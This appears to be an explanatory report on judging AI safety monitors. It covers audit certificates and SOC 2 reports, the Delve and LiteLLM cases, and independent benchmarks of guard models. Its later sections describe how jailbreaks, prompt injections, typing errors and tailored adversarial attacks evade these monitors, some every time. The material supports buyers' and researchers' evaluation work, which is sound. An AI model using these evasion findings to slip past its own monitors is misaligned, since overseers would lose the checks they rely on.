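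Acme can answer its questions about the organisation from the certificate, which shows that an outside body has examined how Harbourgate manages AI and that the hosted product is in scope. But the first surveillance audit may not happen until June 2027. If Harbourgate updates the monitor daily, it has already made more than 170 updates since the certification decision.

Most of Acme's questions about the monitor remain open. Acme doesn't know the detection rate at the threshold it plans to use, or how often the monitor will flag harmless messages from shoppers. It also doesn't know how well the monitor performs against an attacker who adapts to it, or whether the monitor tends to miss the same requests that Acme's own assistant mishandles. The certificate doesn't identify the base model, and it couldn't show whether Acme's software sends tool calls to the monitor, since that depends on Acme.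 AWS similarly tells its customers that they remain responsible for their own controls when they build on its services.

Acme can ask the certifier whether the certificate is still valid and what it covers, and the certifier must normally answer. This guards against an expired or altered copy. The statement of applicability would be more informative, but the standard only requires a vendor to make its list of controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". The audit report is confidential unless Harbourgate agrees to share it.

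### SOC 2

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A licensed accounting firm carries out the examination and issues a report containing its opinion, so strictly speaking no company is "SOC 2 certified", although many advertise themselves that way.

For a SOC 2 report, the management of the vendor, Harbourgate, describes the system it wants examined and asserts that its controls meet the chosen criteria. The accountant then gives an opinion on the description and the controls. In a Type I report, the opinion covers whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed as of a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months. Because a Type I report does not cover operation, it can describe a good update-approval procedure that staff have barely begun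 to use.

Management also chooses which of the AICPA's five categories of criteria apply. Every SOC 2 report covers security, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. Security here mostly means protecting Harbourgate's own systems and data, for example by controlling who can log in, responding to incidents and approving changes. It would be a security failure in this sense if an intruder read Acme's messages on Harbourgate's servers, but it might not be one if Harbour Screen failed to flag a jailbreak.

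Processing integrity concerns whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. That sounds closer to what Acme needs, but the accountant judges it against the vendor's own commitments. If Harbourgate promises customers a verdict on every request within half a second, its controls can satisfy the criteria even when many of the verdicts are wrong. A promised detection rate would give the accountant something more relevant to examine. The AICPA's criteria mention penetration testing, in which hired specialists try to break into a system, as one way for management to check its controls, but do not require it. Such a test may also focus on the servers without testing the monitor's judgement.

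The system description can also omit parts of the product, covering the hosted service but not the self-hosted version, for example. Harbourgate can exclude a supplier's controls too, such as those of the company that hosts its base model, as long as the report discloses this. The accountant's opinion assumes that customers operate certain controls themselves, so Acme should look for the section that lists them. For a monitor, these might include blocking flagged messages and turning off any trial mode.

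Acme would still learn more from a Type II report than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the report lists each control, the accountant's test of it and the result. For example, if the accountant sampled 25 updates to Harbour Screen and found that one went out without approval, the report should disclose that exception even when the overall opinion is favourable. Vendors usually share the full report only with customers and serious prospects, often under a confidentiality agreement.

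### Product certificates and laboratory tests

Acme would need a different kind of document to get an outside verdict on Harbour Screen itself. ISO/IEC 17065 sets the rules for bodies that certify products, processes and services. Where their evaluation involves testing, the testing has to meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratory competence. It requires a laboratory to use suitable methods, evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements and report results for the items it actually tested.

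| Document | Issued by | What the assessor examines | What it could tell Acme about the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Certification body | The vendor's AI management system | Whether the vendor manages the monitor under a recognised system |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Accounting firm | The vendor's controls over a period | Whether staff followed procedures for access, incidents and changes |
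| Product certificate under ISO/IEC 17065 | Product certification body | A specified product | Whether the monitor met the scheme's requirements |
| Test report under ISO/IEC 17025 | Laboratory | The items it tested | How many test messages one version flagged |

If a laboratory reported that Harbour Screen 4.2 flagged 950 of 1,000 randomly sampled harmful messages, the measured detection rate would be 95%, uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points either way from chance alone. Acme couldn't learn from the report whether 95% is good enough, or whether version 4.3 does as well. A product certificate can answer the first question if its scheme sets a minimum rate, but a poor monitor could pass a scheme with weak requirements. Frequent updates also complicate product certification, because the certifier has to decide which changes require a new evaluation.

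The two approaches can be combined. ISO (2025) notes that certifiers can build ISO/IEC 42006 into wider schemes for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065. Newer schemes such as AIUC-1 add technical tests to an audit of controls.

### The case for certifying the organisation

The best argument for management-system certificates is that monitors are updated often. A test result describes only one version of a monitor, but Acme will also rely on the next hundred. Their quality will depend on whether Harbourgate tests each one, who can stop a bad release, and how quickly Harbourgate reacts when customers report missed attacks. Auditors can examine all of this, which a laboratory can't do if it sees only the monitor's verdicts.

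ISO/IEC 42001 has requirements on each point. Top management must assign responsibility for the management system, and a designated manager must accept the remaining risks, so someone should be answerable when Acme complains. The reference controls include a way for outsiders to report harm, a plan for telling users about incidents and a channel for staff to raise concerns. The clause on outside products matters because many monitors run on another company's model. A vendor that controls its suppliers properly is more likely to notice a version change like those in Yang's tests. An accountant's SOC 2 Type II report can add evidence that the vendor's staff followed their procedures for months, not only during the week of the audit.

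All of this assumes the auditors did the work, which allegations about the compliance company Delve have called into question. Even a well-run process can produce a weak monitor. Harbourgate could decide that detecting 60% of attacks is acceptable, record its reasons, test every release and meet the target each time. Auditors might challenge the risk assessment behind that figure, but no clause would require a higher one. Without a certificate, though, Acme might have even less evidence, because a vendor that keeps no records of its testing can't show what target it set.

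A certified vendor that counts testing among its necessary controls should have documented test criteria and results. The control on technical documentation also requires the vendor to decide what customers need to know, and the guidance mentions acceptable error rates and known limitations. Acme can ask Harbourgate for the test documentation, including the composition of the test set and the results for the current version. If Harbourgate shares it, Acme can judge whether the target is high enough and whether the test messages resemble its own traffic.

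## How far can the auditors behind a certificate be trusted?

A certificate or a SOC 2 report is only as reliable as the auditors' work. In March 2026, an anonymous author accused the compliance company Delve of arranging audits in which nobody really checked anything. Delve denied this. Days later, attackers put malware into releases of LiteLLM, software that connects applications to more than 100 AI models. LiteLLM had obtained its compliance credentials through Delve, but neither event explains the other.

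### The accusation against Delve

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar left MIT in 2023 to build Delve, a start-up later valued at $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Its platform helps customers gather evidence for a SOC 2 report or a certificate to ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. A separate auditor is supposed to examine the evidence and sign the report or certificate.

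In December 2025, a few hundred Delve customers received an email claiming that the company had exposed their audit reports in a public spreadsheet and that the reports were fraudulent. Someone at one of those customers then investigated with people at other customers. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) alleged that the platform gave customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions, and that audit firms signed them without real checks.

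The leaked reports are the main evidence. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes a textual analysis that found nearly identical standard wording in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports contained the same auditor conclusions, including a sentence with a word missing.

Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies that the company issues compliance reports. It describes Delve as an automation platform and says that independent, licensed auditors issue the reports and that customers can bring their own auditor. It also argues that some overlap is expected because many companies adopt the same controls. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve described its templates as "starting points only", which customers must revise.

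Even if Delve never signs a report, as it says, it could still have written the conclusions that an auditor signed. Shared wording doesn't show whether it did, because honest auditors also start from standard text. Timing would be better evidence. IANS reports an allegation that some conclusions were written before the observation period ended, when no auditor could honestly have concluded that controls had worked throughout it. Anyone with dated drafts could check whether this happened.

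### The malware in LiteLLM

On 19 March, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while preparing its own releases. According to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026), a malicious version of LiteLLM reached PyPI, the public library of Python software, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and a second followed soon after. Both were built to collect passwords and cloud credentials and send them to an outside address.

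PyPI quarantined the malicious LiteLLM versions after about 40 minutes. A researcher at FutureSearch, the firm that first reported the problem to PyPI, found that a bug had made the malware crash, which exposed it. At the end of March, users were downloading LiteLLM about 3.5 million times a day, according to TechInformed. At an even rate, that would be nearly 100,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many of those could have been of older, safe versions.

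LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 credentials. TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve had handled the work behind them. Four days later, in an announcement that did not mention Delve, LiteLLM said it would seek both credentials again, using new independent auditors and Vanta, another compliance platform.

Delve offered its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. On 3 April, the founders called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign". According to a digest of TechCrunch's reporting by UDLAP, a Mexican university, Delve dropped some audit firms from its network, and Kaushik also conceded that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, an admission of poor quality but not of fabrication.

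In a lawsuit filed on 1 April, the plaintiff accuses Mercor, which supplies data to AI companies, of failing to maintain basic security. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) links the case to a "fraudulent compliance startup", but the lawsuit does not settle the matter either, because its claims are only allegations and concern Mercor's security.

### Would an honest audit have prevented it?

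LiteLLM identified three weaknesses that made the damage worse. Several jobs shared one build environment, the build tools could read long-lived release credentials, and the release process automatically accepted new versions of Trivy. A careful auditor might have noticed all three, since SOC 2's security criteria cover access, changes and suppliers. But the criteria do not require a company to pin the version of every tool it uses, and an auditor who sampled LiteLLM's releases before 19 March would have found no malware in Trivy.

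Apostol argues in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that standard compliance audits do not in themselves stop malware that arrives through outside software. LiteLLM's later history supports this. By 30 March it had rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger security checks, but on 21 October attackers got malware into another release. Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues (2026), who include LiteLLM's chief executive, reported that the attackers had to defeat several independent controls to do it.

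The malware is therefore not evidence that LiteLLM's audits were fake. Even a flawless audit for either credential would not have shown how well a monitor detects harmful messages. Information security still matters to a monitor's buyer, because a vendor whose releases carry malware could expose every message it screens. Whoever is right about Delve, a buyer could not tell from the credentials on LiteLLM's website how the auditors had worked.

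### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A vendor normally chooses and pays its own auditor, and it usually wants a clean report quickly. The buyer, who would suffer from a bad audit, has no part in the contract. Suppose an auditor is tempted to skip its tests and issue a clean report. Let s be the staff costs it would save, and L the future fees it would lose if an honest report drove the client to a more lenient firm. Let c be the chance that someone catches the auditor cheating, and P the penalty. Cheating pays when

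s + L > cP.

If s is $4,000, L is $6,000 and P is $100,000, cheating pays if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. A good reputation raises P because the auditor has more to lose, but it deters cheating only if someone is likely to notice.

Compliance platforms can make L much larger. An auditor that gets 20 such clients from one platform might lose all of them by being strict, which would raise L to $120,000. Cheating would then pay even if the auditor were certain to get caught.

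Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warns auditors against depending on one platform for referrals or letting it set their deadlines. A platform that sells the audit as part of a package and controls the fee may impair the auditor's independence. Some contracts require the auditor to pay the platform for access to evidence.

Similar concerns were circulating before the accusation against Delve. In *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026), Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described reports from high-volume providers that were identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes for this work, so it has an interest in the complaint, but a buyer with two such reports can check the claim by comparing them.

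Accounting firms also undergo peer review, in which another firm examines a sample of their work, usually every three years. The firm under review normally chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has some of the same conflict of interest as an auditor paid by its client. A reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file also can't tell whether it matches the firm's others. In May 2026, the AICPA therefore told reviewers to look for unreasonable timelines and untailored work. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), reviewers who find such signs may compare several engagements, often about five. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because the auditor did not tailor them, the work breaches professional standards.

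This should raise c, the chance of getting caught. The AICPA has also proposed stronger rules on evidence and risk assessment, though Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026) reports that they were not final as of 22 August.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effects of changing these incentives comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain factories to hire private auditors, who measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, stayed in the ordinary system, in which plants pick and pay their own auditors.

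For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers did back-checks, repeating the measurements at some of the plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both systems at once also reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the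 largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

In the formula, random assignment and central payment removed most of L, because a plant could no longer dismiss a strict auditor, and the back-checks raised c. The researchers introduced these changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A scheme that copied only the central payment might achieve much less.

The lesson about incentives probably applies to audits of monitor vendors, who have the same reason to prefer a lenient auditor, but the size of the effect may differ. The law required Gujarat's factories to be audited, and the regulator could shut down a plant that polluted too much. Monitor vendors mostly seek certificates by choice, so they could avoid a stricter scheme by using one that still let them pick the auditor.

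The Gujarat auditors knew how to measure dust, and their main failing was dishonesty. An honest auditor of a monitor could still overrate it by using attacks that are too easy. Random assignment wouldn't fix that, and a back-check that repeated the same attacks would give the same inflated result.

Back-checks could work well for tests of monitors. If the vendor keeps a copy of the tested version, a second laboratory can send it the same 1,000 messages and compare the results. Confirming afterwards that a risk meeting took place is much harder. A large deployer or an insurer could also choose and pay a tester itself, which would copy part of the Gujarat design without waiting for a new institution.

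### Checking the chain

Acme Retail has to decide how much to trust Harbourgate's certificate and SOC 2 report. The two documents have different lines of oversight.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | Certification body | Licensed accounting firm |
| Who oversees the issuer | Accreditation body | State accountancy board, plus peer review |
| Where Acme can check | The accreditation body's directory and the certifier's records | The state's licence register and the AICPA's peer-review records |
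| What Acme should request | The statement of applicability and, if Harbourgate agrees, the audit report | The full report, including tests and exceptions |

Acme should start with the accreditation body behind the certificate, because anyone can print an accreditation logo. It should confirm that the body belongs to the international arrangement under which accreditation bodies recognise one another's work, then look up the certifier in that body's directory and check that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. A certifier may be accredited to audit information security but not AI management.

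When Acme asks the certifier to confirm the certificate's details, it should take the certifier's contact information from the accreditation body's directory, since a forged certificate could carry a false telephone number. The online database IAF CertSearch also lists accredited certificates. If Harbourgate's is missing, Acme should ask why before concluding that the certificate is forged.

For the SOC 2 report, Acme can look up the accounting firm's licence and its latest peer review. Outsiders can examine peer-review records. Rubbinaccio (2026) searched 24,041 of them for *Who Audits the Auditors?* and identified 261 firms that do SOC 2 work, though Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which sells compliance software. Acme should check whether the firm's review included SOC 2 work. Even if it did, a favourable result from before May 2026 may be based on only one SOC 2 file.

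IANS recommends asking whether the auditor has a business relationship with the vendor's compliance platform and how many clients it audits each year. A firm that issues 400 reports a year with four qualified people can spend about two and a half person-days on each. A low price can also be a warning. DeepDelver recalled Delve cutting a $15,000 quote to $6,000 while adding an ISO 27001 certificate and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have paid only $30 an hour.

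Acme should pay the most attention to the full report. The accounting firm AAFCPAs (2026) warns that a report with no exceptions can be a cause for concern, because most organisations have some. Acme should also look for tests that consist only of asking Harbourgate's staff whether they follow a procedure. If Acme has a report by the same auditor on another supplier, it can compare the two, much as the AICPA now advises peer reviewers to do.

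Acme can also spot-check the report by picking one update to the monitor from the period the report covers and asking Harbourgate for the test results, the approval and the date of each. If Harbourgate can't produce them, Acme has reason to doubt the report, even if the auditor's licence and peer review are in order.

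## What have independent tests of guard models found?

Harbourgate's certificate and SOC 2 report don't give Acme Retail a detection rate for Harbour Screen, so Acme might look for tests by people who don't sell monitors. Harbour Screen is invented, but researchers have tested dozens of real monitors that Acme could buy or download instead. Their results differ widely. One guard model ranked first in one study but misclassified most of the new prompts in another.

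### Five products and a one-line question

Mariaccia and colleagues at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), an AI safety centre in Paris, published BELLS in July 2025. They tested five products, chosen partly for their market prominence: Lakera Guard, NVIDIA's NeMo, Meta's Prompt Guard, Protect AI's LLM Guard and WhyLabs' LangKit. They compared these with six generalist models, which they simply asked whether each prompt was harmful.

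The test had 990 plain prompts, some harmless, some borderline and some harmful, and more than 5,000 prompts disguised with jailbreaks. GPT-4 had the best overall score. It flagged 86.8% of the disguised harmful prompts, almost the same share of the plain harmful ones, and 1.5% of the harmless ones. Lakera Guard flagged 77.8% of the disguised harmful prompts and 66.5% of the plain harmful ones, and had a false-positive rate of 10.1%.

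Two of the products rarely flagged harmful prompts unless they were disguised. LLM Guard flagged 79.9% of the disguised harmful prompts but only 0.2% of the plain ones, and Prompt Guard flagged 54.5% and 4.9%, respectively. (The paper's summary table swaps the labels for these two columns, but its breakdown by type of harm shows that the lower rates belong to the plain prompts.) LLM Guard flagged none of the plain prompts about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

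LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are built to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, not plain requests for a weapon, so this result counts less against them than it may seem to. NeMo, the strongest of the five products, passed each prompt to GPT-3.5 with detailed instructions, so it was a prompted generalist. BELLS therefore provides little evidence about guard models trained to recognise harmful content. Mariaccia and colleagues did run one of those, Llama Guard 4, on the plain prompts, and it did worse than the generalists in most categories. In the "expert advice" category, however, it flagged 46.7% of the harmful prompts, compared with 30% for GPT-4 and 3.3% for DeepSeek V3.

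### Thirty-three systems on the same prompts

BELLS-O (2026) filled much of that gap. Waibl and colleagues used a grant from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to test 33 systems. They measured speed and cost as well as detection and false positives, because a monitor that adds three seconds to every reply may be useless to a shop even if it is very accurate.

To test content moderation, which means recognising harmful requests and replies, the researchers assembled 1,400 requests: 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and 300 harmless ones. They wrote some, took some from published datasets and generated the rest with a language model. Two of the researchers approved every request and left out anything borderline. A second set paired 1,300 requests with replies, all of them generated by a model, and one researcher checked a fifth of the harmful pairs by hand. The jailbreak test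 used 19,049 prompts from four collections, and the prompt injection test used 2,228 from two. The researchers gave each guard model text in its usual input format and every generalist model the same short question about whether the text was harmful.

The table lists some of the leading systems for each task. The times and costs are for one message at a time. For jailbreaks and prompt injection, they are averages over both tasks.

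| Task | System | Type | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per message | Cost per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard-8B | Guard model | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.13 |
| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.06 |
| Harmful requests | Ministral 3B | Generalist | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | $0.03 |
| Harmful replies | Ministral 3B | Generalist | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | $0.01 |
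| Harmful replies | Qwen3Guard-8B | Guard model | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.09 |
| Harmful replies | GPT-5.2 | Generalist | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.95 |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Dedicated detector | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | Free tier |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 | Generalist | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | $1.05 |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard | Dedicated detector | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 | Free tier |
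| Prompt injection | PIGuard | Dedicated detector | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | $0.07 |
| Prompt injection | gpt-oss-120b | Generalist | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.46 | $0.14 |

On content moderation, Waibl and colleagues found that the best guard models and the best generalists detected about the same amount, with no statistically significant difference. The typical specialised system was about five times faster. If Acme's assistant needed five checks of its output before answering a customer, GPT-5.2 would add 5.6 seconds and Qwen3Guard 0.65 seconds, although the second figure leaves out network time. Checking a million replies would cost $950 with GPT-5.2 and $86 with Qwen3Guard, and the Qwen3Guard figure would fall to about $11 if Acme had enough traffic to process many replies together.

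Further down the ranking, specialised and generalist systems overlap so much that a buyer can infer very little from a system's type. The specialised systems detected between 94.9% and 18.3% of harmful requests, with Google's ShieldGemma-2B the lowest. OpenAI's free moderation service detected 74.1%, and Microsoft's detected 52.9% in its single run. The generalists detected between 93.5% and 61.9%. A system with a good overall rate can also perform much worse in particular categories. GPT-5.2 detected 89.5% of harmful requests but only 66.6% of those about self-harm, and OpenAI's moderation service detected only 38.0% of those about manipulation, which includes scams and phishing. Each category had 100 prompts, so these two category figures are uncertain by up to about nine points either way.

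Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but the sample is so small that its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%. At that rate, if one message in 1,000 were harmful, as in the earlier base-rate example, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct. Acme could estimate the rate more precisely by running a few thousand of its own harmless messages through the monitor.

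### When a harmless request looks like an attack

Lakera Guard detected the most jailbreaks, but it also flagged most of the harmless requests in the same test. It would flag 953 of 1,000 harmful requests and 819 of 1,000 harmless ones, while GPT-5.2 would flag 905 and 159. The other dedicated detectors also flagged many harmless requests. The median false-positive rate was about 50% for all the dedicated detectors, including Lakera Guard, compared with 14% for the general-purpose models.

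These rates depend on which messages count as harmless, and changing the labels can reverse the ranking. Suppose someone puts a gardening question inside text that tries to make the model drop its rules. Waibl and colleagues label that message harmless because the person doesn't want anything harmful. A vendor could reply that ordinary customers don't write such messages, that the sender is probably testing the defences, and that a detector of manipulation attempts should flag them. By that standard, most of Lakera Guard's false alarms would be correct detections, and GPT-5.2 would have missed about 84% of these attacks.

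The vendor's view is reasonable for messages whose wrapper is plainly an attempt at manipulation, but it fits other parts of the test less well. Lakera Guard flagged 20.2% of the harmless requests that were simply written in languages with few speakers online, though a customer who writes in Zulu, for example, isn't attacking anyone. It also flagged 20.3% of the 300 harmless requests in the moderation test, which had no wrapper.

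Check Point reports a false-positive rate below 0.5% for customers who have calibrated the product, whereas Waibl and colleagues used the default policy. The default threshold is the most sensitive of four levels, so a calibrated version would probably raise fewer false alarms and miss more attacks. Acme can't learn from either figure what both rates would be at the threshold it chooses.

The 81.9% average is also less reliable than its precision suggests. It combines results from three sets of harmless prompts, one of which is a single sentence disguised in 836 different ways. Lakera Guard flagged 95.9% of that set, 96.2% of a set of 210 separate prompts, and only 53.6% of a set of 899 prompts derived from 100 requests.

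The generalists' lead on jailbreaks had exceptions too. On a collection of jailbreaks that people had used or shared online, four of the five dedicated detectors flagged at least 89%, while the best generalist, GPT-5.2, flagged 84.2%. That collection has no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to measure how often the detectors raise false alarms. For one type of disguise, the median system flagged only 11.6% of the harmful requests. Two detectors flagged 90% and 100% of them, but they also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless requests in the same disguise.

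### Why dedicated detectors led on prompt injection

Lakera Guard and PIGuard detected the most prompt injections, over 90% each, while no generalist detected more than 69.2%. PIGuard had a false-positive rate of 0.3%, so it wasn't flagging everything unusual. These results give some independent support to Lakera's preference for a dedicated detector on this task.

Most of the detectors' lead over the generalist models comes from one of the two datasets, which mixes English and German prompts. Many of its injected instructions would do little harm. Lakera Guard detected 91.6% of the injections in that dataset and PIGuard 85.2%, while the best generalist detected 50.0%. On the other dataset, the two detectors scored about 99% and GPT-5.2 scored 96.0%.

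The question put to the generalists may explain much of the difference. Waibl and colleagues asked them whether a text was harmful, not whether it contained an injected instruction. If an injection tells the model to write a poem, "not harmful" is a fair answer, but the test counts it as a miss. A deployer could ask about injected instructions instead, but these results don't show how much that would help. The test also used fixed prompts, so it doesn't settle Lakera's larger claim that an attacker can persuade a language-model monitor not to raise an alarm.

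### New prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025), a researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, tested whether guard models do as well on prompts that are probably new to them. The study ran ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 of which came from public collections of jailbreaks, harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, and most put a suspicious request in a professional or personal setting, such as academic research or a company security review. The acknowledgments name no funder.

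The table shows six of the ten models. The first two columns give accuracy, the share of prompts that a model classified the way Young expected. The last column covers all the harmless prompts.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
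| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

Qwen3Guard lost 57.2 points on the new prompts, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost 6.5. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the 145 new prompts, which is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's fall but large enough to leave the ranking of several models uncertain. For instance, the gap between Qwen3Guard and WildGuard on the new prompts could be due to chance.

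Young concludes that buyers should care most about how well a guard model copes with unfamiliar prompts, and suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or Llama Guard 3 1B may be better choices than Qwen3Guard where new attacks are likely. One reason for caution is that these two models, which had the smallest losses, also failed to pass about a third of the harmless prompts, far more than any of the others (see the last column of the table). Since 135 of the 145 new prompts called for a refusal, a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 93% on them, so a model that flags freely will appear to cope well with new attacks. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B also started at 56.2%, which left less room for its score to fall.

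The data also has smaller problems. Young's prompt counts for each source add up to 1,545 instead of 1,445, so the exact make-up of the public set is unclear. Young also wrote the new prompts partly by considering what might get past the guard models, which is a sensible way to find weaknesses but makes the score a poor estimate of performance on real traffic.

Young also reports that two guard models sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. The Granite model, for example, wrote a fake news article when it was asked to judge a request for one. Young found these cases with an automated search for long, conversational responses and checked a sample by hand.

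A customer would see such an article only if the deployer displayed the monitor's output, which few would do. The more likely danger is that the deployer's software misreads the output. If Acme's program blocks a message only when it finds the word "unsafe", it will let the message through when the monitor writes an essay instead of a verdict. Waibl and colleagues tested the same Nemotron model in its usual input format, and it gave a readable verdict on all 1,400 requests. The failure may therefore depend on the format or the kind of prompt. A deployer can guard against it by blocking any message for which the monitor returns no clear verdict.

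### How Qwen3Guard could lead one test and fail another

Qwen3Guard-8B detected 94.9% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O but classified only 33.8% of Young's new prompts correctly. One possible explanation is that it had seen the public prompts, or similar ones, during training, though Young acknowledges that the results can't prove this. BELLS-O offers a partial check because Waibl and colleagues wrote 300 of its harmful requests themselves. Qwen3Guard detected 91.0% of those, compared with 97.9% of the ones from published datasets. Familiarity may have raised its detection rate there by a few points, but it seems unlikely to explain most of a 57-point fall.

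The kind of prompt probably matters more. Waibl and colleagues kept a request only if two people agreed that it was clearly harmful. Many of Young's new prompts would not have met that standard. In one, a customer asks a shop for a late refund because a grandmother has died. Another asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and Young groups it with nine other "boundary" cases. The guard models let these ten prompts through 87.8% of the time. Young counted each of those results as a miss, so at least nine of the ten must have been labeled "refuse". Many parents and safety officers would say that refusing the question about chemicals is wrong.

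The refund request shows a different mismatch. Acme may well want its assistant to refuse late refunds, but that is Acme's own rule, and a guard model that checks for violence, fraud or self-harm can't be expected to apply it. A deployer would have to write the rule into the monitor's policy, if the monitor accepts one, or enforce it in the refund system.

The way Qwen3Guard's verdicts were scored may have added to the difference. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", it can answer "controversial", which Waibl and colleagues counted as harmful. Had they counted it as harmless, Qwen3Guard's detection rate would have been 82.3%, and it would have dropped from first place to seventeenth of 24. Counting it as harmful added no false alarms, but the test contained no borderline messages, where such false alarms would occur. Young describes how the software read "safe" and "unsafe" labels but doesn't mention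 "controversial". If the software treated that label as safe, Qwen3Guard would have lost points on the ambiguous requests that make up much of the new set.

The two scores can both be right because Qwen3Guard is good at recognising blunt requests for harmful things but lets through many requests that are suspicious only in context. Acme has reason to worry about the second kind. Someone trying to steal its customer records probably wouldn't say so, and might well pose as a supplier who needs to check some details, much as in one of Young's examples. But a real supplier might send the same message, and no monitor could tell the two apart from the words alone.

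### Typing errors and tailored attacks

In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 models at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Thirteen were guard models from Meta, IBM, Google, NVIDIA and an academic group. The other two were Mistral 7B, a general-purpose model, with two different sets of instructions. Each model classified 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones, first as written and then in altered forms.

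Most models missed few of the unsafe prompts as originally written. Llama Guard 3 8B, which accounted for more than half of all guard-model downloads from the Hugging Face website at the time, missed 1%, while the worst model missed 28%. When the researchers reworded the prompts to be less direct, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32%. It missed 20% when they added ordinary typing errors, counting a prompt as missed if any of five kinds of error got it past the model.

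The four Granite Guardian models missed almost none of the misspelled unsafe prompts, but typing errors in safe prompts raised their false-positive rates from 1–3% to 7–62%, depending on the model and the kind of error. For a shop whose customers type on their phones, these false positives could be worse than missing a few attacks. Lakera Guard behaved similarly in the jailbreak test, where it often flagged prompts only because their form was unusual.

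A guard model that catches most jailbreak attempts can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Bassani and Sanchez combined each of 100 unsafe prompts with 84 publicly shared jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 10% of the resulting messages on average, but for every prompt it missed at least one of the 84 combinations. Nine of the 15 models tested failed on every prompt in this way. An attacker who can retry needs only one combination to succeed, but a vendor is more likely to publish the average miss rate.

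Attacks tailored to each monitor did the most damage. The weakest version tested evaded the monitors 44.5% of the time on average. The strongest evaded every monitor at least 81% of the time, and six of them every time. The researchers could compute these attacks because they had the models themselves. They did not check whether a message that evaded the monitor would also get a harmful answer from the model it protects, so these are failure rates for the monitor alone.

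Bassani and Sanchez warn that the good results don't prove a model is strong, since a model that recognises 100 very unsafe prompts may still miss subtler ones. Poor results are more informative, because a monitor that misses a blatant request after a small change of wording has a real weakness, even if the researchers used only a few prompts to find it.

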